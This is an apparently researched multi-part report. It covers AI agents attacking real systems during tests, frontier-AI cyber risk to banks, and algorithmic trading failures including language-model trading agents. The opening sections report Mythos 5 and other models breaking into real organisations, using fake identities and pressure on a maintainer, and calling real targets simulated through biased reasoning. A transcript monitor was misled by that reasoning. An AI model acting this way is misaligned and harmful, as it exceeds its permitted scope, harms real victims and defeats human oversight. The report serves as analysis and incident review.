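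Anthropic's seven runs each took 10 to 34 hours of active work and were over before anyone looked for a problem, so a faster response in July would not have stopped any of them. The delay after the January run mattered more. That run took place in the same firm's test environment as the later ones and had the same kind of fault. If someone had read its transcript at the time, the two firms could have closed the connection before the other six runs.

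Outsiders sometimes noticed the attacks before the testers did. PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, whereas Anthropic did not learn of it until its July review. The public challenge on GitHub probably came before AISI's alert, since the agent had time to react to it. But neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed the break-in.

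Anthropic's tests reveal a weakness in monitoring models' written reasoning, which OpenAI now does more widely. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated and the monitor accepted this. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. In the research model's case, however, the written reasoning revealed the attack. It would therefore be sensible to check each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without.

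### Whether a model knows its target is real

Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output the model had received during the PyPI run, one output per copy. The copies attributed 79 percent of the outputs to real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1 percent of its actions. The model could recognise a real system but rarely did so while pursuing the flag.

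Researchers replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added stronger evidence that the network was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from 11 percent, but it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route. In 22 percent of the replays with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

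These results do not prove that Mythos 5 was lying. Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In 19 percent of the actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the translation contained signs that they were real. But the translations sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

On 23 October, AISI published an analysis of its own case, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and Anthropic published a separate one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes an AISI experiment that started from the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious change. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or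 stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still attacked in every replay, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 replays. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also often attacked in situations where they said an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question, and only three models showed a clear gap when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real.

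Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would be unlikely if the mistakes were random.

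A model may act against a target even after identifying it as real. Opus 4.7 did this and treated its actions as permitted. In Anthropic's replays, it acted against the real company 69 percent of the time, and a record showing that the business was years old barely changed that rate. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23 percent, and most of the remaining activity was harmless browsing. A firm instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

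In both sets of experiments, telling a model that a target was off limits worked much better than giving it evidence that the target was real. OpenAI's preliminary tests of standing instructions suggested the same. But the effect of an instruction can fade. A reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the decision, but in only 40 percent when the model took three turns between the reminder and the decision.

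### Whether newer models behave better

Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution was forbidden. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models do better. The newer models may have been trained better, or may be better at noticing that researchers are testing them.

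The dispute is hard to settle because a model's behaviour may depend on what it infers about the test. It is more likely to attack if it infers that its surroundings are fake, since the attack would harm no one, but more likely to hold back if it infers that researchers are testing its conduct. Both inferences are correct in a simulation, so the results may overstate or understate how readily the model would attack a real target.

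Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays of AISI's incident. Järviniemi and colleagues read its reasoning and think that awareness of being tested may partly explain this.

There is also evidence that training has an effect. While developing Mythos 5, Anthropic removed a set of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It worried that they made the model lazy, and employees preferred the version without them. Later it gave a broader set of such exercises to a copy of the model from midway through training. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic now regards the removal as a mistake.

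Training can also make a model more dangerous. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the company. But a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained on tasks open to reward hacking did so in 38 percent of runs.

Training clearly matters, although the extra exercises might also have made the copy quicker to classify a situation as a possible test. Newer models are not always safer. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulation more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replays of the incident because it detected the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

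### Operational failure or alignment failure

*Alignment* is the degree to which a model reliably acts as its developers intend, including by staying within the limits they set. In July Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had told Claude that it was offline, so Claude arguably had reason to treat every system it encountered as part of the exercise.

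This is partly true. A sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a prompt that named the permitted targets might have prevented some. The January run went wrong only after a command to quit failed.

But the misleading prompts cannot explain AISI's case, where the agents had internet access by design and Mythos 5 still referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". Models also differed widely under the same conditions in Anthropic's simulated exercise, where the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 percent for Mythos 5. If the set-up were the main cause, changing the model should have made less difference.

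Anthropic itself withdrew the claim. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: reasoning biased towards a convenient conclusion, and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. This explanation fits the evidence better than the withdrawn claim. In September the company added that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

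Anthropic's new rules for outside testers are mainly operational. Evaluations should have no internet access by default, and testers should confirm beforehand that each task can be solved. Every run should have a real-time monitor. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording, "You do not have internet access", was a claim about the environment that turned out to be false.

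### The charge of marketing

Most of the details in Anthropic's disclosures make poor advertising, which weakens the suspicion that the company, like OpenAI, was seeking publicity. Claude got into the three organisations through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and Anthropic also published its own training mistake and the failure of one of its monitors. AISI, which sells no models, reported the fake identities and the pressure on the maintainer. Because the victims Anthropic had reached were unaware of the break-ins, the company could have stayed silent, at least for a while.

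Self-interest is easier to see in how Anthropic presented the events. In its July post, Anthropic compared its incidents favourably with OpenAI's and stressed that its latest model had stopped by itself, although the replays later suggested this was mostly luck. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded to the AISI incident by calling for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate agents safely, which directs attention to the tests and away from Mythos 5.

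Giving outsiders access is the best check on such framing. In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who were free to share confidential information. Staff had already found the January incident only because they were preparing records for METR. In the six weeks after its first report, Anthropic revised the number of incidents, the known damage and its explanation of the cause.

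## Claude Mythos and the security of banks

On 7 April 2026, three months before OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. The model, a forerunner of Mythos 5, which AISI tested, could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Central banks and financial supervisors soon began asking whether an attacker with such a model could disable many banks at once, and whether the banks could recover.

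### Who could use the model

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in a line of video-software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

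Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon and did not expect all of them to be careful, so it first gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair software. Project Glasswing began with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic planned to offer models of this class more widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. In October it opened three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, who face fewer blocks than ordinary users.

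Giving some institutions early access to frontier AI models for cyber defence puts the others at a disadvantage. The European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, points out in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that the leading developers are outside the EU. It argues that limiting access to selected institutions or countries would fragment Europe's single market in finance and leave attackers a way in through the weakest banks.

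Officials started questioning banks within days of the announcement. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, cites a Reuters report of 15 April that the European Central Bank (ECB) was going to ask bankers about the model. In May a British industry forum brought financial firms, the authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre together to discuss their response, according to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026).

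### What the models could do in tests

The BIS economists rely on two kinds of test by AISI. One is a set of 95 capture-the-flag tasks at four levels of difficulty. At the expert level, Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6 percent of the time, more often than any earlier model. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks later, succeeded 71.4 percent of the time. The difference is small for a test of this size. The timing matters more, because Anthropic's restrictions kept this level of skill out of wider circulation for only a few weeks, after which preventing misuse also depended on OpenAI's safeguards.

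The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from early steps such as stealing a login to taking control of the whole network. Each model had ten attempts and could use up to 100 million *tokens*, the fragments of text or code that a model reads and writes, in each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. GPT-5.5 also completed them, but neither model did so in every attempt.

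The simulated networks were small and had no one defending them, so the Bank of England cautions that the results do not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended target. The attack on Hugging Face provides only some of the missing evidence, because that company had working defences but not a bank's controls on payments.

The evidence on speed is clearer. In one AISI task, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to work out how a finished program operates, which took a human expert about 12 hours.

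Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. That would cost $5,000 to $10,000 on Mythos Preview, about a fifth as much on other frontier models, and as little as $50 to $100 on the cheapest models. Anthropic charges $25 per million tokens that Mythos Preview reads and $125 per million that it writes, so 100 million tokens cost $2,500 if the model only reads and $12,500 if it only writes. The BIS estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 fits a model that writes between a quarter and three quarters of the tokens.

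The lower figures are the price of the tokens, not of a successful attack. A cheap model may get stuck halfway every time, and even the best models fail often enough to affect the cost of a success. If one attempt in five succeeded, for example, each successful takeover with Mythos Preview would cost $25,000 to $50,000 on average. A criminal group could afford even that, so the conclusion that cost will not stop serious attackers still holds.

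### Why banks are exposed together

Competing banks run much of the same software, including open-source components that thousands of other companies use. They also rent computing power from the same few firms. The U.S. Treasury's *Financial Services Sector Risk Management Plan* lists reliance on a limited number of cloud providers as a risk, and warns that shared utilities can become single points of failure for the whole sector. Small banks often depend on outside suppliers even more than large ones do.

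Relying on the same supplier can make banks far more likely to fail together. Suppose each of five banks has a 1 percent chance of a week-long outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that all five have one in the same year is one in ten billion. If all five depend on one supplier with a 1 percent chance of such an outage, that chance rises to one in a hundred.

Many banks still depend on old systems, which makes flaws slow to fix. Staff have to confirm that a flaw is real, find every system that contains it, work out which services depend on those systems, and test the repair before it goes live. They also have to keep the bank connected while they work, because customers expect to pay and withdraw money at any hour.

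### From one flaw to a run on the banks

The European Systemic Risk Board fears that attacks of this kind could lead to a loss of confidence in the financial system, though several things would have to go wrong first.

The sequence starts with a flaw in a component that many banks use. People who discover a flaw usually give the software's maker 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish the details. This practice worked when discoveries were rare and skilled people needed days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working exploit. The Board now estimates that this takes minutes or hours. A bank that receives many critical patches at once must either test them properly, which leaves it exposed for longer, or skip tests and risk breaking its systems.

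An exploit may give the attacker access only to a minor machine. To threaten the bank, the attacker still has to get from there, without staff noticing, to the systems that hold account balances or send payments. AISI's 32-step test roughly imitates this process, but it doesn't include staff who might notice the attack.

An attacker could also damage a bank's records. The bank would notice wiped records almost immediately, but if the attacker quietly changes balances, the bank may process days of genuine transactions on top of false figures and then have to check every one.

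Payments stop at this point, possibly because the bank or its supplier stops them. An institution that cannot tell which records are right may prefer to send nothing, and the Bank of England lists shutting down a shared service as a precaution among the ways that disruption could spread. The Office of Financial Research, part of the U.S. Treasury, studied 137 lenders in the repo market, where financial firms borrow cash overnight or for short periods against securities. It found that a one-day outage at a single lender would typically have little effect. But *Repo market exposed to $100 billion-plus cyber tail risk, OFR warns*, an article on Risk.net, reports that the worst outcomes were severe, because lending is concentrated and because an outage does more harm at some times of day than at others.

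Withdrawals would turn a technical failure into a financial one. A bank lends out or invests most of what its customers deposit, so even a healthy bank cannot repay everyone at once. Customers who do not know whether their bank is affected have a reason to withdraw their money while they can. Officials may be unable to reassure them if nobody yet knows how far the damage extends.

The evidence is weaker for the later stages of this sequence. AISI has measured models' ability to break into a network and move through it, but no test has measured what an AI-enabled attack would do to payments or depositors. The evidence for those effects comes from planning exercises and from bank runs with other causes.

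### Whether cheap tools favour the attacker

Aldasoro and colleagues accept that attackers and defenders will both use frontier models, but argue that defence takes more work, because a bank has to protect every system all the time and an attacker needs only one way in. Even if the same tool makes both sides' work easier, the attacker may gain more.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 exploitable flaws and fixes each one in time with 99.9 percent reliability. The chance that it fixes all of them in time is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent, so it will probably leave at least one open.

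An attacker who gets in through one flaw still has to complete many steps to take over a bank's systems, and the defender needs to catch only one of them. If the bank has a 10 percent chance of noticing each of 32 steps, the chance that an attacker completes them all unseen is 0.9^32, or about 3 percent. Each step also leaves traces in logs, which a defender's model can read as easily as an attacker's model can. Defenders can also use models to look for flaws in their own code before anyone else does. Security fixes to the Firefox browser rose sixfold in a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

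This reply is weaker if attackers can afford many attempts. An attacker with a 3 percent chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of getting through at least once in 20 attempts, which would cost $100,000 to $200,000 with Mythos Preview at the BIS prices. That calculation assumes the bank learns nothing from the 19 or so attempts it catches, and a bank that learned nothing would be negligent. The balance between attacker and bank therefore depends less on the models than on how quickly the bank acts on what it detects, which varies greatly between banks.

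The official bodies disagree mostly about timing. The European Systemic Risk Board expects attackers to have the advantage in the short to medium term and defenders to benefit gradually over the next few years. The Bank of England leaves the question open. It notes that defenders may find the best models easier to use for now, since developers restrict access and heavy use is expensive, but it expects those barriers only to delay misuse.

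Banks also have less incentive to search for flaws than the public would like, because a bank that finds a flaw in shared software pays for the search while every other user benefits. Aldasoro and colleagues use this to argue for coordinated scanning and information sharing, and the argument holds whether the models help attackers or defenders more.

### The worst case in the National Risk Register

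The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July 2026, is the public version of its assessment of the most serious risks to the country. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* summarises the register's worst case for finance. In this scenario, a sophisticated attack on financial infrastructure overwrites the data on hard drives, and restoring the systems could take years. People lose confidence in account balances and transaction records, and widespread withdrawals threaten the stability of the financial system.

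The Cabinet Office's *Malicious attack*, an undated entry on the register's website, describes a similar scenario. A hostile state or a criminal group attacks one of the networks that banks use to settle transactions with each other. The attack disables both the main system and an available backup. The network is down for at least a week, then works only partly for a few weeks. Recovery could take months, and permanent loss or corruption of data is "a strong possibility". The two accounts may describe different attacks, which could explain why the estimated recovery time is months in one and years in the other.

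These describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", not a forecast. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that this term means the worst plausible version of a risk, once planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. The Cabinet Office entry does not mention AI, and the scenario does not depend on it. According to the guide, however, AI can make such attacks faster and more efficient and bring them within reach of more people. That makes the scenario more likely without changing what happens in it.

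### Rebuilding from bare metal

The Financial Stability Board monitors the global financial system for the G20 group of large economies. On 31 August it released a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He told institutions to prepare for disruption at many firms at once, and asked that they be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

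Bare metal is a computer with nothing installed on it, not even an operating system. An ordinary recovery copies lost files back onto machines that still work. This is unsafe after a destructive attack, because the attacker's programs may survive in the operating system or in the accounts that control permissions, and damage the restored files again.

A bare-metal recovery therefore begins with new or completely erased machines that are not connected to the damaged network. Staff install the operating system and the bank's programs from copies they can verify, recreate the accounts and permissions, and close the hole that the attacker used. Then they load the data from a backup that the attacker could not reach and compare it with the records of other banks and payment networks. They reconnect the machines last. If a hole is still open at that point, an attacker can get back in, as OpenAI's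 agents did soon after the company rebuilt its package server.

A bank that loses every machine could still recover from the outage if it has a clean, separate copy of its records and has practised rebuilding its systems. Without such a copy, it may have lost its own proof of who owns what.

One of the method's limits is that the backups may also contain false data. Suppose a bank keeps daily copies for 30 days and an attacker alters balances for 45 days before anyone notices. Every copy then contains false figures. The bank can correct some of them using other banks' records, since both banks record a payment between them, but transfers between its own customers may be recorded only in its own files.

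Recovery also has to be fast, because companies can fail while they wait for payments, even if the bank eventually restores every balance. The Bank of England has raised the idea of a "stand-in facility" that would provide a minimum level of service during the rebuild. It is considering whether to expect the systems most important to the country's financial stability to have such a facility or to be capable of a bare-metal rebuild in an isolated environment. In July it had not yet required either.

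Rebuilding many banks at once would be harder still. Banks usually plan to recover with help from suppliers, and the Bank of England warns that in a system-wide attack suppliers may be unable to support all their clients at once. A bank that could rebuild in a week if it were the only one attacked might take much longer if 50 others needed the same engineers.

### What supervisors have done

The ECB made the most concrete demand, telling the large banks it supervises to assess the new threat without delay and to draw up a comprehensive action plan with specific measures by 31 October 2026. The European Systemic Risk Board followed on 25 June with its formal warning to the authorities that oversee European finance. It asked them to ensure that payment and settlement systems are adequately protected, and admitted that there is not yet a fully effective way to contain the risk.

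In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued joint guidance in May. It covers familiar precautions, such as repairing flaws faster, keeping track of suppliers' software and limiting who can reach important systems. The Bank's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, a voluntary exercise that started in April, examines what would happen if a cloud provider failed. A single bank's own exercises are likely to miss this kind of shared failure.

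G7 finance ministers promised in May to share more information and to map the risks that AI models pose to the financial sector's security. In his letter, Bailey went beyond banks and asked governments to support the safe release of the models, over which financial supervisors have little power.

The ECB's deadline has passed, but a written plan does not prove that a bank can rebuild its systems. A timed rebuild on empty machines would be much better evidence, especially if several banks and the suppliers they share attempted it in the same week.

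### No systemic attack so far

No attack using a frontier model has yet brought down a financial system. In early September, The Record reported that software makers were issuing more patches but that attackers had not widely exploited the newly disclosed flaws.

This is mildly reassuring, because if a model and a few thousand dollars were enough to disable a bank, some criminal group would probably have tried it by now, and the public would have heard about a successful attack. The official warnings are also less independent than their number suggests, because they draw on many of the same AISI tests, and Bailey, who signed the letter to the G20, is also governor of the Bank of England.

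But a few quiet months are weak evidence about the risk of an event that planners consider rare. Intruders can also wait inside a network before doing damage. And for most of this period, the strongest models were available only through their developers, who could limit access or block harmful requests. The Bank of England cites evidence that open-weight models, which people can run without these controls, trail the best closed models by four to eight months. That interval, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, ends between August and December 2026.

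## Automated trading, from the 2010 flash crash to language-model agents

Bank supervisors worry about deliberate attacks, but stock markets have also suffered sudden, expensive failures that nobody intended, when trading programs ran exactly as coded. Two well-documented examples date from 2010 and 2012, and US markets now have safeguards designed to contain such accidents. Those programs followed fixed rules, but since May 2026, customers of a large US broker have been able to let language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trade for them.

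### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling futures contracts tied to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, to protect itself against further losses. The order covered 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces the findings of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate US markets.

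The company used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly it sold. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the whole sale took about 20 minutes.

Trading volume was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and soon began trading them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In 14 seconds shortly after 2.45 p.m., these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

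At 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m., an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover, even though the program kept selling until about 2.51 p.m.

By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move. So many paused or withdrew at once that some shares had no real buyers left. Orders to trade at any price were then filled at *stub quotes*, absurd prices that dealers post only because the rules require them to quote something. Some shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

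The exchange's pause helped because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time, but the firms' own pauses did harm by removing buyers while the selling continued.

After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. They cancelled only trades at least 60 percent above or below the 2.40 p.m. price, so someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $17 did not.

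Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded that the crash had no single culprit (Chilton's *Crash Cart*, 2010). It fits Perrow's idea of a normal accident better than the Morris worm or the Hugging Face attack does, because the selling program, the high-frequency traders and the safety pauses all worked as designed and the damage came from their combination.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

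Knight Capital's accident began with a faulty software update. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) reconstructs what happened on 1 August 2012. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped this function whenever a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest the function. In July 2012 Knight reused the old function's on-switch for a new feature and meant to delete the old code. A technician updated only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

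When the market opened at 9.30 a.m., the new orders switched on the old function on the eighth server. The function had no working counter, so it kept sending orders. Knight turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

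Over 45 minutes, that is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. Popper (2012), writing in *The New York Times* the day after the accident, calculated about $10 million a minute from Knight's first estimate of $440 million. Both figures are averages. The final loss depended on how long the orders continued and the prices Knight got when it unwound the positions.

Knight could have found the fault before the market opened at 9.30 a.m. From 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails about an error that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up at the open, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes trying to stop the problem.

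Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians looked for the cause while the orders kept going out. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in about one second.

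The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to The Trade, a financial news site. Most of the money Knight lost went to the firms and people it traded with, so the public as a whole lost far less than Knight did. But the losses threatened Knight's survival, and it merged with another trading company the following July.

### How markets stop and undo trades

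A *circuit breaker* is a rule that halts trading automatically when prices move too far. The market-wide breakers did not trigger during the 2010 flash crash. Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved breakers for individual large stocks, which paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. Today's market-wide breakers stop US share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20 percent.

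A later system, Limit Up-Limit Down, blocks trades outside a band around a stock's recent average price, so a sale at one cent cannot happen. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) models a version in which the band for a large stock extends 5 percent above and below its average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

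Exchanges can reverse a trade fairly easily by cancelling it, because the shares and money do not finally change hands until after the day of the trade. But cancellation can hurt people who traded in good faith. If a dealer buys a share and resells it, and the exchange cancels only the purchase, the dealer owes a share it does not have. Fear of such cancellations was one reason firms stopped trading during the 2010 flash crash, so regulators set clearer rules for what counts as an error.

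Other controls apply to the firms that send the orders. A rule the SEC adopted in November 2010 requires US brokers to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken or duplicated, before they reach the market. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have a *kill function*, which immediately cancels all their unfilled orders. A kill function cannot undo a completed trade. If Knight had used one after a minute, it would have avoided most of its loss but still owned the shares it had bought by then.

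These controls work only if firms build them properly. The SEC's rule had applied for about a year when Knight's accident happened, and Knight's staff had concluded that the company complied. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to make offers in the live market after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could make similar errors. It later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement case under the rule.

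### Why similar traders are riskier together

A share price reflects the judgments of many traders. If their mistakes are unrelated, most of the errors cancel out because some traders overvalue the share and others undervalue it, but a mistake they all make stays in the price.

Let *s* be the variance of each trader's error, a measure of how widely the error varies. Let *c* be the correlation between any two traders' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. For *n* traders, the variance of the average error is

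*s* × (1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*c*)

If each trader's error has variance *s* and the errors are unrelated, the average error of 100 traders has variance 0.01*s*. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3)*s*, or 0.307*s*, about 31 times as large. Ten times as many traders would reduce this only to 0.3007*s*, and no number of traders can bring it below 0.3*s*, because averaging does not reduce the errors they share.

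By this measure, 100 traders with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones. The correlation between AI models may be higher. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. If that study used the same formula, the correlation was about 0.68.

### Experiments with language-model traders

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how similarly seven language models trade. They gave each model 64 invented market situations, which varied in recent price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between the asset's price and its true value. They then removed the part of each model's trading that this gap explained and compared the rest.

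More capable models behaved more alike. The researchers ranked capability with general tests unrelated to finance. Capability and whether two models came from the same company together accounted for 48 to 58 percent of the differences in correlation between pairs, depending on the test. Combining any number of such models would remove only about half of a single model's variance.

Sharing a developer made no significant difference, which led Ross and colleagues to conclude that using models from more companies would not solve the problem. The evidence for this is weak because only three of the 21 pairs had a common developer. The study lists eight models, two from each of four companies, but only seven took part. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, so the link with capability is less certain than the statistics suggest. Two good models may also trade similarly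 because both respond sensibly to the same price trend, not because they share a mistake.

The researchers then built a simulated market for a single asset. Its true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through and dropped to $90 after another third. Language models replaced a growing share of the other traders, who bought and sold at random. Each run used copies of one model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

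With accurate information, the market improved as the models' share grew. When models did all the trading, the average gap between price and true value ranged from about $1.33 with Gemini to $2.10 with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three but traded the most cautiously, so it corrected wrong prices more slowly.

False information reversed the result in another set of runs, where every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the asset was worth 25 to 30 percent less than its displayed value. The more agents took part, the further the price strayed. When agents did all the trading, the average gap was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42 percent of Sonnet's trades pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100 percent when the comments were harmless.

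This shows that agreement between models can help in one situation and cause damage in another, but the test was harsh. The comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they follow instructions. No agent had a different source of news, and no experienced investor was there to profit from the mistake by buying cheaply. The researchers ran each condition only three times.

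The experiments also do not directly establish the claim in the paper's title. Ross and colleagues found that more capable models trade more alike, and that models trading alike can destabilise a market, but they did not compare markets across a full range of capability. The models they tested were also much less capable than the best available by the time the study came out in September 2026.

### Missing limits in published trading agents

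Wang and Saxena examined 15 trading agents described in academic papers. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to finish its reasoning. None describes checking both the source of a news item and whether a second source confirms it. Seven of the agents have published code, and none of that code enforces a limit on losses or positions independently of the model. One agent's code lacks the risk controls that its paper describes.

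These are research designs, and none of the published code can place a real order. A paper may leave out controls that a working system has, and a broker can add its own. But developers reuse these designs. TradingAgents, the most popular, has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. It takes over four minutes to make a decision, which is a long delay if the model has to decide whether to stop trading.

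To see what could happen without these limits, the researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model held 300 shares and was shown recent prices, sometimes with a false report that the company was under investigation. The DeepSeek and Gemini models sold every time they were shown the report, and Luna sold 77 percent of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

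The models differed much more when there was no news. Luna never traded on price changes alone. The DeepSeek model often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and the Gemini model sometimes bought.

The researchers put up to 800 agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market for one stock worth $100. The false report alone lowered the price by 0.1 percent. With DeepSeek agents in the market, the report caused a fall of at least 5 percent in 2 percent of runs with 100 agents, 92 percent with 200 and 100 percent with 300.

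The speed of the agents' selling explains much of the price drop. Together, 400 agents held 120,000 shares. With no agents present, a selling program sold that many shares over ten minutes, and the price fell only 2.6 percent. The agents sold almost as many within about four minutes, faster than other traders could buy them, and the price fell by more than 9 percent.

Agents could also make other shocks worse. The table shows the deepest average fall in price, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents. The last column is for a crash modelled on the 2010 flash crash and triggered by something other than the agents.

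| Market | False report | Selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Agents that need a second news source | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Agents that must stop trading after a set loss | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
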